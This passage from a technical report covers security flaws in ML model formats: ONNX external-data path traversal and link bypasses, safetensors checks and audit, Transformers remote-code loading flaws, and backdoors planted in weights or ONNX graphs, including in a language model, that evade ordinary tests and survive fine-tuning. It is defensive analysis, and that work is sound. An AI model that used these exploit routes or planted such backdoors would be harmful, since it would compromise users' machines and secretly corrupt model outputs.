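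The attacker still has to retrieve the notes. They could appear in a public prediction server's output, as in JFrog's TensorFlow example, or Ana could save the model again with its weights included and share it. OSV's *GHSA-cmw6-hcpp-c6jp* leaves out this step when it describes a single malicious model as enough to steal secrets.

### Repeated fixes to the onnx package

Developers have had to correct the handling of these paths in the `onnx` package several times:

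| Flaw | What an attacker could do | Cause | First version with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2022-25882 | Read files | The location leads out of the model's folder | 1.13.0 |
| CVE-2024-27318 | Read files | A differently written path gets past the first fix | The release after 1.15.0 |
| CVE-2025-51480 | Write files | The location leads out of the folder when the victim saves a model | Unclear |
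| CVE-2026-27489 and CVE-2026-34447 | Read files | The location is a symbolic link | 1.21.0 |
| CVE-2026-34446 | Read files | The location is a hard link | 1.21.0 |
| CVE-2026-49114 | Write to files | Someone has planted a symbolic link where the victim saves a model | 1.21.0 |
| CVE-2026-34445 | Crash the program | The model gives an enormous length | 1.22.0 at the latest |

NVD's *CVE-2022-25882* describes the original flaw, in which the package accepted paths such as the one to Ana's notes. Pedram Hayati, who later found one of the symbolic-link flaws, explains why the first two fixes fell short in *Two Incomplete Fixes for a Path Traversal Vulnerability in ONNX (CVE-2026-27489)* (2026). He writes that the first fix only checked whether a path began with `../`, so a path could still reach the same place by entering an ordinary folder and then going up twice. NVD's *CVE-2024-27318* records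 this as a bypass of the 2022 fix.

The second fix moved the check into one C++ function that the Python loader always had to call. This function allowed symbolic links, despite a comment in its code to the contrary. A symbolic link is a file that points to another file, and the operating system normally follows it automatically. When the function checked whether the location was a regular file, the system checked the link's target, so a link to a regular file passed.

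NVD's *CVE-2026-27489* and GitHub's *GHSA-P433-9WV8-28XJ* (2026), the advisory for CVE-2026-34447, describe the same mistake. The attack requires the link to exist on the victim's disk, so the `.onnx` file alone is not enough. An attacker can supply the link in a ZIP or tar archive, and unpacking the archive recreates it.

A hard link is harder to recognise than a symbolic link because it is a second name for the same stored file and looks the same as the first. The only clue is that the system counts two names for the file. OSV's *CVE-2026-34446* (2026) reports that `onnx.load` checked for symbolic links but missed hard links. It rates the severity 4.7 out of 10, partly because the attack is complex.

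In 2022 a commenter on the first fix suggested a better check, which would follow all links to find the file's real location and then confirm that it was inside the permitted folder. This required a newer version of C++ than the project used at the time. Hayati also recommends comparing complete paths, but the Python example in the article uses `os.path.normpath`, which tidies the text of a path without following symbolic links. Code copied from the example would therefore still have the flaw that Hayati discovered.

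### Flaws that allow writing

The `onnx` package also uses `location` when a user saves a model, for instance after converting it. A flaw in this step can let an attacker change a file, such as a startup script, to run code later.

NVD's *CVE-2026-49114* describes one such flaw in the function `save_external_data`. The function checked whether the file existed and then opened it in a separate step, without refusing symbolic links. An attacker who could write to the folder where the victim saved the model could put a symbolic link there. The function would then add the model's data to whatever file the link pointed to, such as the victim's list of log-in keys. Write access to that folder is more likely on a shared server than on a personal computer.

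Other accounts of the file-writing flaws conflict. In April 2026, GitLab's *GHSA-q56x-g2fj-4rj6* (2026) described several problems in `save_external_data`, including this one and a possible bypass of the path check on Windows. OSV's *CVE-2026-49114* (2026) treats that advisory as another name for the symbolic-link flaw. CVE Reports' *GHSA-Q56X-G2FJ-4RJ6* (2026) instead connects it to CVE-2025-51480, which lets a crafted model write outside the intended folder when the victim processes the model.

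The difference matters because an attacker would not need access to the victim's folder to exploit the 2025 flaw. CVE Reports appears to have merged two separate flaws, so its account is weak evidence for which version fixed the older one. The Windows bypass is also uncertain, as Cybersecurity Help's *Path traversal in onnx* (2026) notes that the advisory had not fully verified it. Anyone who saves or converts untrusted models should use a current version, because it uses the same protected function to open files for both reading and writing.

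### The four-layer defence

The current version of the `onnx` package combines four checks, so that a mistake in one need not expose a file. ONNX's *External Data Security* sets out where each applies, and ONNX summarises all four in its documentation for onnx-ir, a library for inspecting and changing models:

| Layer | What it does | Reading | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Path containment | Works out the real path, with every `..` and symbolic link followed, and checks that it is in the model's folder | Yes | Yes |
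| 2. Symbolic links | Refuses a location that is itself a symbolic link | Yes | No |
| 3. Secure opening | Guards against links at the moment of opening the file | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Hard links | Refuses a file that has more than one name | Yes | No |

The second and fourth layers do not apply to writes, because the file may not exist yet. The model checker applies every layer except secure opening, because it examines the path without opening the file.

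Secure opening addresses a problem the other checks can't solve, which is that another program can replace a file with a link after its path is checked but before it is opened. On Linux 5.6 and later, and on recent versions of macOS and FreeBSD, the package has the operating system enforce the folder limit when it opens the file, which leaves no gap between the check and the opening. On older systems, the package rejects a path that ends in a symbolic link, opens the file, and then confirms that it is the same file it checked.

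The release notes for ONNX 1.22.0 list a fix for this kind of race, so 1.22.0 is a better minimum version than the 1.21.0 given in the advisories for the reading flaws.

The evidence is weaker for Windows, where the package has code to refuse links but the project's tests for symbolic and hard links do not run. The path comparison can also mishandle letter case, which makes the package reject a valid file but does not let a forbidden one through.

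Other tools from the same project follow different rules. onnx-ir allows symbolic links that stay inside the model's folder, and it leaves a short time between checking a file and opening it. It also skips all checks unless the program sets `base_dir`, the folder that the data should stay in. `base_dir` is unset by default, so a developer who uses onnx-ir with untrusted models has to set it to the model's folder.

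### Checks on offset, length and other attributes

An external-data entry can be unsafe even if its path is safe. The entry is a list of text keys and values, and older versions of `onnx` copied every key into a Python object without checking it, which caused CVE-2026-34445. `onnx.load` processes the entries automatically, so the attack can work even if the user never runs the model or its checker.

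Corgea's *ONNX* gives the example of a tensor with a length of 9 petabytes. The loader would try to set aside that much memory, and the program would crash or freeze. A model could also corrupt an object by using a key such as `__class__`, which Python reserves for the object's type. The advisory suggests that this might lead to more complex attacks but does not describe one.

The two accounts differ on negative offsets and lengths. Corgea says a negative offset can make the loader read parts of a file it should not. According to ONNX's document, a negative offset causes an error, while a negative length makes Python read to the end of the file. ONNX's explanation matches how Python reads files. The extra data would still come from a file that had passed the path check.

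The package now checks these entries in three steps:

1. It accepts only five keys (`location`, `offset`, `length`, `checksum` and `basepath`) and ignores any others with a warning.
2. It requires the offset and length to be whole numbers of at least zero.
3. Just before reading, it checks that the offset and length fit within the actual file.

In the linear layer's 32-byte data file, B starts at byte 24 and is 8 bytes long, so it ends exactly at the end of the file. A length of 9 would fail the third check. This check also works if a program builds the entry another way and bypasses the first two.

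### External data in ONNX Runtime

ONNX Runtime has its own code for reading external data, so updating the `onnx` package does not protect it. In December 2025, years after the first fix to `onnx`, the runtime's developers merged *Address security issue of loading arbitrary files as external data* (yuslepukhin, 2025), which rejects absolute paths and paths that lead outside the model's folder. Safety's *SFTY-20260305-43507* (2026) lists versions of ONNX Runtime before 1.24.1 as vulnerable.

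The change stopped many legitimate models from loading. Hugging Face's software keeps downloaded files in a folder called `blobs` and puts symbolic links to them in another folder, where users find the model, so the real data file is outside the folder that ONNX Runtime was checking. Users asked for a way to relax or turn off the check. yuslepukhin replied that removing it was not an option, but offered to let applications list permitted folders.

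ONNX Runtime's *Enable Robust Symlink Support for External Data (HF Cache Support)* solved the problem another way, by making ONNX Runtime also follow the link to the model file itself and accept data from the folder where that file is stored. The `onnx` package still refuses a location that is a symbolic link, so a harmless cached model may load in ONNX Runtime but fail in `onnx.load`.

The developers then found other ways to reach outside files that the new check did not fully cover. When a program loads a model from memory, the runtime doesn't know the model's folder, and a gap in the check could let such a model use `..` to reach other files. ONNX Runtime's *Fix validation for external data paths for models loaded from bytes* closed that gap. *Validate sparse tensor external file paths* added the check for sparse tensors, which a different function had been reading without it. All of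 these flaws, like the one in the TensorRT code, involve reading files.

ONNX Runtime's *onnxruntime 1.25.0* lists further work on path validation and an upgrade of the runtime's copy of ONNX to 1.21.0. The sparse-tensor and TensorRT fixes came after 1.24.1, so users who load untrusted models should install the newest release rather than that one.

### Unofficial sources and CVE-2026-28500

The `onnx` package also had a function for downloading models, `onnx.hub.load()`. If a program requested a model from an unofficial GitHub repository, the function displayed a warning and asked the user to confirm. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-28500*, the option `silent=True` made the function download the model without the warning or the request for confirmation.

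The function also compared the file's hash, a short value calculated from its contents, with one in a published list. This check gave no protection against a malicious repository. The list came from the same repository as the model, so an attacker could change both (GitHub, *GHSA-HQMJ-H5C6-369M*, 2026).

The project fixed this vulnerability by removing the feature, starting with the first release candidate of version 1.21.0, according to GitHub's advisory, which was updated in June. GitLab's *CVE-2026-28500* (2026) also lists 1.21.0 as fixed. NVD's description still dates from March 2026, when no patched version was known.

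GitLab rates the severity 8.6 out of 10, which seems high for a missing warning. The developer had to request both the unofficial repository and the silent mode, and a standard ONNX model does not run arbitrary code when it loads. An attacker would still need a second weakness, such as one of the several external-data flaws that versions up to 1.20.1 also had.

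## What weight-only formats rule out and what they leave

Weight-only formats avoid many of the problems of TorchScript and ONNX by leaving out the program, the graph and any path to another file. Hugging Face released the best-known one, safetensors, in September 2022 so that people could share weights without using pickle.

### A safetensors file, byte by byte

Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, the documentation for the format's Rust library, divides a file into three parts:

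1. Eight bytes that give the length of the header.
2. The header, a piece of JSON text that lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position.
3. The tensors' numbers, one tensor after another.

Suppose a file holds only the table of weights from the linear layer, under the name `w`. The table has two rows and three columns of four-byte numbers, so the numbers take up 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 bytes. The header is:

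```
{"w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,3],"data_offsets":[0,24]}}
```

`F32` means 32-bit floating point. The offsets show that the numbers for `w` start at byte 0 of the third part and end just before byte 24. The header has 57 characters of one byte each, so the whole file is 8 + 57 + 24 = 89 bytes long:

| Bytes | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | The number 57 |
| 8 to 64 | The header |
| 65 to 88 | The numbers 1, 0, 2, 0, 3, 1 |

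A few lines of Python can write this file without the safetensors library, which then reads it normally:

```python
import struct
from safetensors.numpy import load

header = b'{"w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,3],"data_offsets":[0,24]}}'
numbers = struct.pack("<6f", 1, 0, 2, 0, 3, 1)
file = struct.pack("<Q", len(header)) + header + numbers

print(len(header), len(numbers), len(file))   # 57 24 89
print(load(file)["w"].tolist())               # [[1.0, 0.0, 2.0], [0.0, 3.0, 1.0]]
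```

The library's own writer pads the header with trailing spaces to a multiple of eight bytes, so the numbers start at a position in memory that processors can handle easily. Here the header grows to 64 bytes and the file to 96.

The header may also have a `__metadata__` entry for descriptive text, such as the name of the library that produced the weights. Its values must be strings.

### What the reader checks

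Hugging Face's reader compares the header with the rest of the file before it returns any tensor. The source code in docs.rs' *safetensors/tensor.rs* shows how it would respond to various changes to the 89-byte file:

| Change to the file | Check that fails | What the check prevents |
|---|---|---|
| The header length becomes 200,000,000 | The header can't be longer than 100,000,000 bytes | A huge header that uses up time and memory |
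| The header length becomes 500 | The header must end within the file | Reading past the end of the file |
| The number type becomes `CODE` | The type must be one of 20 that the library knows | Data of an unknown kind |
| The shape becomes [2000,3] | The shape and type must match the number of bytes between the offsets | A tensor that appears larger than its data |
| The offsets become [4,28] | The first tensor must start at byte 0 | Unused bytes that could hide something |
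| A second tensor also has the offsets [0,24] | Each tensor must start where the one before it ends | Many tensors that reuse the same bytes |
| Someone adds or removes bytes at the end | The last tensor must end where the file ends | A second file hidden after the first, or missing data |

Safetensors' rule against overlapping tensors limits how much memory a file can take up when loaded. Without it, a small file could describe thousands of large tensors that use the same few bytes, and a program that copied each one could run out of memory. The library's tests include a file in which ten tensors share the same 16 bytes. Safetensors also has no compression, so the tensors take up about as much memory as they do on disk. NumPy's .npz files can be compressed, and Hugging Face's documentation notes that a small one can expand to an enormous size.

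PyTorch's restricted unpickler lacked the size check before version 2.10.0 (CVE-2026-24747). The check can still fail if the multiplication overflows. Computers store whole numbers in a fixed number of bits, and a result that is too large can wrap around to a small one. An 8-bit counter, for instance, holds values from 0 to 255, so 16 × 16 comes out as 0 instead of 256. A 64-bit counter also wraps around, at much larger numbers, so an attacker could choose a huge shape whose calculated size matches the offsets. Hugging Face's reader detects the overflow and rejects the file.

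The reader does not enforce the documented rule that the header must begin with `{`. According to a comment in the code, this check was planned for version 0.4.0, but it is still disabled in a later release. The reader therefore loads a file whose header begins with a space, although a stricter reader would reject it.

### Which routes to code execution remain

Safetensors rules out execution by design because the format has no instructions for a reader to carry out. Someone could put source code in `__metadata__`, but the reader treats it as text and never runs it.

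The safetensors format also rules out running code by referring to it. The header has no field for a class, function or path, and its offsets can only refer to bytes in the same file. Publishers often split a large model across several safetensors files and add a JSON index that shows which file holds each tensor. The index is not part of the format, so the loading library must handle those file names safely.

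A bug in the code that reads a safetensors file could still let the file run code, so *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* slightly overstates the protection when it says the format "prevents code execution entirely". But the safetensors library has much less code that could contain such a bug. Hugging Face's documentation compares its roughly 400 lines with 210,000 in the software for HDF5, the format of older Keras models. The 400 figure is out of date, since the library's main source file now has almost 900 lines before the tests, but the difference is still very large.

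Some formats for storing numbers are less strict. Zhao and colleagues class NumPy's .npy and .npz files as weight-only and secure, along with safetensors. But a NumPy array can also hold Python objects, and NumPy saves such an array as a pickle. *DITTO* (2026), which presents a scanner for pickle models, therefore lists NumPy files among those that may contain a pickle. NumPy refuses to load these arrays unless the program sets `allow_pickle=True`, so anyone who receives a .npy file should leave that option off.

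### The 2023 audit

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, hired the security company Trail of Bits to review the safetensors library. Two consultants spent a week on it in March 2023. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023), in *Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, reported ten problems, none of them of high severity. None allowed a file to run code when a safetensors reader opened it. By the end of April, Hugging Face had resolved nine of the ten. The main ones were:

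| Problem | Possible consequence | Hugging Face's response |
|---|---|---|
| The reader accepted extra data after the last tensor | One file could be valid in two formats | The reader now rejects extra data |
| The size calculation could overflow | A malicious file could crash the program | The reader now detects overflow |
| The documentation did not forbid two header entries with the same name | Two readers could load different tensors from one file | The documentation now forbids this |
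| The script for converting PyTorch files used an unrestricted `torch.load` | A malicious pickle could run code during conversion | The script now shows a warning and asks for confirmation |
| The reader does not look for infinite or undefined numbers | A model could give meaningless results | The documentation now mentions this |
| The reader accepts tensors with no numbers in them | Readers might treat them differently | Unresolved, because PyTorch produces such tensors |

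A file that is valid in two formats is called a polyglot. The auditors made safetensors files that were also valid ZIP, PDF, Keras or TFRecords files. Someone could test the safetensors model and find it harmless, while another program opened the same file as a Keras model and loaded something quite different. (The auditors' report is itself a polyglot. It is a PDF that also opens as a ZIP archive, with the four example files inside.)

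According to Hugging Face's documentation, the rule that every byte must belong to a tensor prevents polyglots. The rule stops the simplest method, which is appending a second file to the first. But the auditors also described a method that uses the header length, which occupies the first bytes of the file, where many other formats put their identifying signature. The limit on the header's length blocks only some of these signatures. A program should therefore open a .safetensors file with a safetensors reader rather than guess the format from the contents.

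To prevent such confusion, the auditors recommended that the format begin with its own signature and version number. They also wanted Hugging Face to replace JSON in the next version, because JSON readers handle some details differently. For example, if two entries have the same name, Python's built-in reader uses the last, while a popular Go reader uses the first. The current format still begins with the header length and uses JSON.

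Writing the library in Rust made the problems less serious. A Rust program normally stops with an error when it tries to read outside a block of memory, while the same mistake in C++ can expose or overwrite other data. The auditors rated the library's arithmetic and input checks as weak but its memory safety as strong, so most of the mistakes they found could only crash a program.

The conversion script was the exception, and its fix was only a warning. In February 2024, HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could hijack Hugging Face's online conversion service, which also opened models with `torch.load`. Converting an untrusted pickle to safetensors can be unsafe even if the resulting file is safe to open.

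The audit covers a March 2023 version of the library, from before the developers added number types smaller than one byte. The auditors therefore did not review the extra calculations these types need to find where each tensor ends.

### Flaws in other readers

Because safetensors is so simple, many developers have written their own readers, and these do not all have the same checks. *Integer Overflow in safetensors-cpp Enables Heap Buffer Overflow via Malicious Model Files*, a report posted on Hugging Face, describes how *safetensors-cpp*, an independent C++ reader, multiplied a tensor's dimensions without checking for overflow. The reader could accept a tensor whose stated dimensions were far too large for its data, and a program that used the tensor could then access memory beyond that data. Hugging Face's reader rejects such files.

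Another report, *safetensors-cpp (syoyo) heap-buffer-overflow READ in csafetensors_get_tensor_data PoC*, describes an out-of-bounds read in the project's newer C interface. The project had tested its reader with malformed files only through the older C++ interface, so the new code had existed for about seven months without such tests. Both reports come from individuals, so they are weaker evidence than an advisory from the project, but they are plausible because the mistakes they describe are common in C and C++.

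In May 2026, *safetensors-poc* claimed that Hugging Face's own library had a high-severity overflow. The function it names, `TensorView::new`, multiplies dimensions without checking for overflow. But in the published source code, loading a file does not call this function. The loading code checks the sizes with overflow-safe multiplication, then creates the tensors directly. The flaw could therefore affect programs that build their own tensors from untrusted shapes, but it does not appear to affect those that only load files.

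A model reader written in Rust can still have memory-safety bugs. In June 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-55093* (2026) described an overflow in tract-nnef, a Rust library that reads models in a format called NNEF. An attacker could choose dimensions whose product wrapped around to a small number, and the library would then return a tensor whose declared size was far larger than its data. A program that used the tensor could read out of bounds or crash. RustSec's *Integer overflow in tract-nnef NNEF tensor parser leads to out-of-bounds read* (2026) rates the severity 6.1 out of 10 and lists fixes in versions 0.21.16, 0.22.2 and 0.23.1. According to Intruder, llama.cpp needed a second fix for a similar overflow in its reader for GGUF, another model format.

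Programs that read pickle files can have memory errors too, even if they don't run the pickle's instructions. MITRE's *CVE-2026-47749* describes one in stable-diffusion.cpp, a C++ program for generating images, and recommends safetensors for users who can't update. This advice is sensible if the program's safetensors reader has the necessary checks. For users who can choose which reader to use, a current version of Hugging Face's library is the safest option, because outsiders have audited it and its tests cover many malformed files.

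### Weights that make a model misbehave

None of these checks can tell whether the numbers in a file are the right ones. In the linear layer, y = Wx + b, suppose an attacker changes a single weight, the last number in the first row of W, from 2 to −10:

| Input x | Output with the original weights | Output with the altered weights |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | (3, 2) | (3, 2) |
| (2, 1, 1) | (5, 3) | (−7, 3) |

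The two models give different answers only when the third input is not 0, so tests that always set it to 0 will not reveal the difference. Such a hidden response is called a backdoor, and the input that sets it off is its trigger. The altered safetensors file is still 89 bytes long, has the same header, and passes every check.

An attacker would usually create a backdoor in a neural network through training rather than by editing the weights by hand. The attacker adds examples to the training data that pair a trigger, such as an unusual phrase or a small mark in an image, with the wrong answer they want. Training spreads the behaviour across many weights, so a reviewer can't recognise it by reading the numbers. Ordinary tests will miss it unless they happen to include the trigger.

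A backdoored model can do harm even if loading it runs no code. If it is used to write software, it could insert a security flaw when its input contains the trigger. If an application runs commands that the model generates, the output could include a harmful one. The file format can't prevent this, so the application has to limit what it does with the model's output.

The weights can also make a model useless. The safetensors reader accepts NaN ("not a number"), which represents an undefined result. Any sum that includes NaN is also NaN, so a single NaN in b would make one of the layer's outputs NaN for every input. A user can detect this by checking the loaded tensors for NaN and infinite values.

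A safetensors file can also use up a computer's resources. The reader accepts a header of up to 100 megabytes and doesn't limit the size of the tensors, since legitimate models can be hundreds of gigabytes. Its checks ensure only that the file contains as much data as it declares. A safetensors file would therefore have to be petabytes long to make the reader try to set aside petabytes of memory, whereas a much smaller ONNX file could do this to older versions of the `onnx` package.

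### Backdoors in the graph

An attacker can also put a backdoor in a model's computation graph without changing the weights. In an ONNX version of the linear layer, a few extra nodes could check whether the third input is 0 and replace the normal output if it isn't. These nodes would use only standard operators, so ONNX Runtime would load the model without any extra library.

HiddenLayer demonstrated this technique in 2024 and named it ShadowLogic. Its researchers took an existing image classifier, object detector and language model and added logic to their graphs that changed the output when it detected a trigger. Like a backdoor in the weights, the added logic changes only what the model predicts and does not start programs or open files.

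| | Backdoor in the weights | Backdoor in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | The learned numbers | The operators or the connections between them |
| Can a safetensors file contain it? | Yes | No |
| Can a reviewer see it? | Not by reading the numbers | Yes, as extra nodes, but they are easy to miss in a large graph |
| What happens if the user trains the model further? | The backdoor may become weaker, but it can also survive | The extra nodes normally stay in place |
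| What happens if the user replaces the weights with trusted ones? | The backdoor disappears | The backdoor can remain |

HiddenLayer reported that its graph backdoors survived fine-tuning, in which a user trains an existing model on new examples. This makes sense because fine-tuning adjusts the weights and usually leaves the graph's structure unchanged. Someone who fine-tunes a stranger's ONNX model should therefore not expect that to remove such a backdoor.

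With safetensors, the user has to get the model's structure from somewhere else. If it comes from a trusted library, an attacker who controls only the weights file can't add this kind of logic. But an attacker who also supplies the model code can put the backdoor there.

### What the format leaves out

A safetensors file does not specify the calculations that use its numbers, so the loading software has to supply those calculations. For example, many networks follow a linear layer with a step that replaces negative results with zero. That step has no weights, so a layer with it and a layer without it could have identical safetensors files.

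Safetensors also can't store arbitrary Python objects. A developer who pauses training may want to save the current settings, the state of the training algorithm and a record of past results. Pickle can save all of these together, but with safetensors the developer has to turn them into tensors or text, or save them in another file.

The rule against overlaps also complicates saving models that use the same tensor in two places. Some language models, for example, use one tensor both to encode input words and to score possible output words. PyTorch can save one copy of these tied weights under two names. In a safetensors file, two names can't refer to the same bytes, so the developer must either store the numbers twice or save them under one name and have the loading code use them in both places.

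Loading code that mishandles tied weights can produce a model that gives wrong answers even though the file is intact. Developers on Hugging Face have discussed tied weights as one reason to test a model after converting it.

### How widely developers use safetensors

In 2025, Casey and colleagues studied how developers of existing models responded to safetensors. They retrieved a list of almost a million Hugging Face model repositories in August 2024 and selected 1,032 that were older than safetensors, had changed in 2024 and contained at least one model file. They examined the 4,889 recorded changes to model files in these repositories.

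Only 418 of the changes, or 9%, added a safetensors file. This figure understates adoption, because a repository needs to add the format only once but may update its models many times. The study also found that 394 of the converted repositories, or 98.7%, kept their old PyTorch files. This implies that about 399 repositories had converted, nearly two in five of the sample.

Few developers converted models themselves. Of the 418 changes, 95.7% came from Hugging Face's conversion tool, which makes a safetensors copy of a model and sends the owner a pull request to add it. The old pickle files remain a risk because a user or program may still load them. The two copies can also differ if the owner updates only one.

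Most owners did not respond to the tool. Across about 35,000 repositories, 83.5% of its pull requests were still open and 13.9% had been merged. The acceptance rate rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024. Hugging Face staff merged 93% of the requests they made.

Casey and colleagues suggest that other developers may not trust the format or the tool. This is possible, but there is little evidence for it. Anyone can ask the tool to convert any public model, so many owners received unsolicited requests and may never have looked at them. Only 27 of the requests had two or more comments from people.

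The researchers also analysed 418 discussions (coincidentally the same as the number of changes) from Stack Overflow, GitHub and Hugging Face. Many developers asked how to load or convert files. Some worried about the dangers of pickle, but one wrote that the main benefit was faster loading. The format does load faster, because a program can read the header and then load only the tensors it needs. Hugging Face reports that this cut the time to load BLOOM, a large language model, onto eight graphics cards from ten minutes to 45 seconds.

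A few developers reported that their models performed worse after conversion. The study suggests that safetensors might damage the weights, but it did not test this. The format stores each number's bytes unchanged, so mistakes in conversion or in handling tied weights are more likely causes. One developer converted a fine-tuned model but kept getting the base model's output, which could mean the tool saved the wrong weights.

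The study can't show how common safetensors is among newer models, because it includes only repositories created before the format existed. Other sources suggest it has become standard for language models. *CryptoTensors* (2025) reports that many leading models now use it as their default format and that transformers and vLLM support it directly. *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (2025) repeats a figure of more than 700,000 safetensors models on Hugging Face. The format became a PyTorch Foundation project in April 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026).

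Kellas and colleagues measured popular repositories at ten points over about two years and found that monthly downloads of pickle models were still rising. Part of the increase probably reflects the growth of Hugging Face, since the number of repositories that met their threshold rose from 2,296 to 16,661.

The most recent count is from October 2026. *DITTO* looked at popular, recently created repositories and found 10,125 files that might contain a pickle. Hugging Face's scanner had valid results for 8,859 of these, which the researchers treated as real pickle files. It had labelled 5,840 of them safe, 2,998 as needing caution and 21 unsafe. Developers therefore still publish thousands of pickle files in popular new repositories, though a count of files does not show what share of new models uses pickle.

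## Where the code comes from when the weights file has none

To load a model from a safetensors file, software also needs the model's architecture, which is the arrangement of its layers and the calculations they carry out. The loading library may already include the architecture, or the user may have written it. Otherwise, it has to come from repository code, the Python files that the publisher puts beside the weights.

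A publisher can do as much with repository code as with a pickle, even if the weights file passes every check. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* found custom code in only about 1% to 4% of the models on Hugging Face, ModelScope and OpenCSG, although publishers created more such repositories over the three years to September 2025. On PyTorch Hub and OpenMMLab, every repository relied on custom code.

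### From a repository name to a model

In Hugging Face's transformers library, people usually load a model with `from_pretrained`, which takes the name of a repository or a local folder. A publisher could share the linear layer as a custom model with four files:

```
linear-demo/
├── config.json                 settings
├── configuration_linear.py     Python code that handles the settings
├── modeling_linear.py          Python code for the layer
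└── model.safetensors           W and b
```

The first file, `config.json`, might contain:

```json
{
  "model_type": "linear_demo",
  "in_features": 3,
  "out_features": 2,
  "auto_map": {
    "AutoConfig": "configuration_linear.LinearConfig",
    "AutoModel": "modeling_linear.LinearModel"
  }
}
```

Normally, `model_type` selects a class from the installed library. Transformers has no class for `linear_demo`, so the publisher adds `auto_map`, which names the Python file and class to use instead. Hugging Face's *Customizing models* shows that an `auto_map` entry can also begin with a repository name, so the code may come from a different repository than the weights.

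The layer's code could look like this:

```python
import torch
from transformers import PreTrainedModel
from .configuration_linear import LinearConfig

print("This line runs when Python imports the file.")

class LinearModel(PreTrainedModel):
    config_class = LinearConfig

    def __init__(self, config):
        super().__init__(config)
        self.layer = torch.nn.Linear(config.in_features, config.out_features)
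        self.post_init()

    def forward(self, x):
        return self.layer(x)
```

Python runs the `print` line when it imports the file and `__init__` when the library builds the model, so both run at load time. `forward` runs only when the model is given an input.

At each step of the call, text from the repository can affect what runs:

| Step | What `from_pretrained` does | How the repository affects what runs |
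|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Reads `config.json` | `auto_map` can name a Python file that handles the settings |
| Class selection | Chooses a class for the model | `model_type` selects a class from the library, or `auto_map` names one in a repository |
| Repository code | Imports the named file, if the user allows it | The publisher wrote everything in the file |
| Construction | Builds the layer with random weights | The settings determine its size and, for some models, which version of a calculation to use |
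| Weights | Replaces the random weights with W and b | The files in the repository determine which reader opens them |

In the last step, Transformers uses safetensors files if the repository has them. If it has only a pickle file, the user depends on the protections of `torch.load`. A publisher can therefore affect which loader runs by leaving out the safetensors file.

### What trust_remote_code permits

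`trust_remote_code` controls whether the library may import code from the repository. It is off by default, so when a model needs such code, the library either fails to load the model or prompts the user for permission. If the user sets it to `True`, the library imports the code without checking it or limiting what it can do.

Permission also covers code that the user has not seen. Repositories on the Hub can change at any time, and the `revision` argument defaults to `main`, the current version, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*. A user who reads the code on Monday and loads the model on Tuesday may run different code. Hugging Face's *Loading models* therefore recommends passing a commit hash, which identifies one fixed version of the repository. If `auto_map` points to another repository, the user has to set that repository's version separately with `code_revision`.

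Zaban and Shani (2026), two researchers at the security company Zafran, report in *FaceHugger* that some loading functions in Transformers recorded the repository's version when they fetched the configuration but did not use it when they fetched the code. If the publisher changed the repository between the two fetches in a single call, the newer code ran. Transformers displayed a warning about the new files but did not wait for the user to respond. Hugging Face has acknowledged the problem.

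An attacker can also avoid `trust_remote_code` by persuading the user to run a script by hand, which no library setting can protect against. In May 2026, the malicious repository Open-OSS/privacy-filter reached about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. Victims had to start its loading script themselves, according to Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated remote code execution in HuggingFace transformers via config injection*.

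### Flaws in Transformers

Several flaws in 2026 affected users who had left `trust_remote_code` off. The main ones were in Transformers and in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio:

| Flaw | Library | Affected versions | Fixed in | Could code run without permission? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-4372 | Transformers | 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, with the `kernels` package installed | 5.3.0 | Yes |
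| CVE-2026-80047 | Transformers | 4.57.0 to 5.16.1 | 5.17.0 | No, but the library saved the code to disk |
| CVE-2026-44827 | Diffusers | All before 0.38.0 | 0.38.0 | Yes |
| CVE-2026-45804 | Diffusers | All before 0.38.0 | 0.38.0 | Yes, if the repository changed at the right moment |
| CVE-2026-44513 | Diffusers | All before 0.38.0 | 0.38.0 | Yes |

CVE-2026-4372 allowed a model's `config.json` to make the Transformers library download and import Python code from any repository, without checking `trust_remote_code`. Transformers can download Python packages from the Hub that speed up attention, the calculation that relates the words in a language model's input to each other. The library copied every field in `config.json` into its settings, including a private one, `_attn_implementation_internal`, that could be set to the name of such a package.

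NVD's *CVE-2026-4372 Detail* lists every version before 5.3.0 as vulnerable, but Pluto Security, which found the flaw, traced it to a change first released in 4.56.0. The narrower range is better supported because Pluto Security identified the code that made the attack possible.

Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions between August 2025 and March 2026. That figure greatly overstates the number of people at risk because the attack also required the optional `kernels` package, which had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period. Many of those downloads went to machines with graphics cards, and such machines often hold valuable credentials.

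Since version 5.3.0, the library ignores the private field and a similar one when it reads a configuration. It also requires `trust_remote_code=True` before it imports a package from outside Hugging Face's own collection of kernels. This requirement matters more because it still works if an attacker finds another way to name a package. Pluto Security would prefer the library to accept only approved fields, since a list of forbidden ones may be incomplete.

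Hugging Face released the fix nine days after Pluto Security reported the flaw, but the CVE appeared 81 days later. Until then, the public notice was one line in the release notes that mentioned a security vulnerability without explaining it. Almost three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

Another flaw let a setting in the repository allow the repository's own code to run. LightGlue, a model that matches points between two images, can contain a second model. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), Transformers 5.2.0 read a value for `trust_remote_code` from the repository's `config.json` and used it for the inner model, even if the user had chosen `False`.

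CVE-2026-80047 was much less serious. A repository can include a `custom_generate/generate.py` file that changes how a language model produces text. CERT/CC, which coordinates vulnerability disclosure, reports that Transformers saved this file in a local folder before it prompted the user for permission. If the user refused, the file stayed on disk but did not run. In versions 4.57.0 to 4.57.6, an ordinary `from_pretrained` call was enough to save the file. From version 5.0.0, the file was saved only if the user also requested custom generation.

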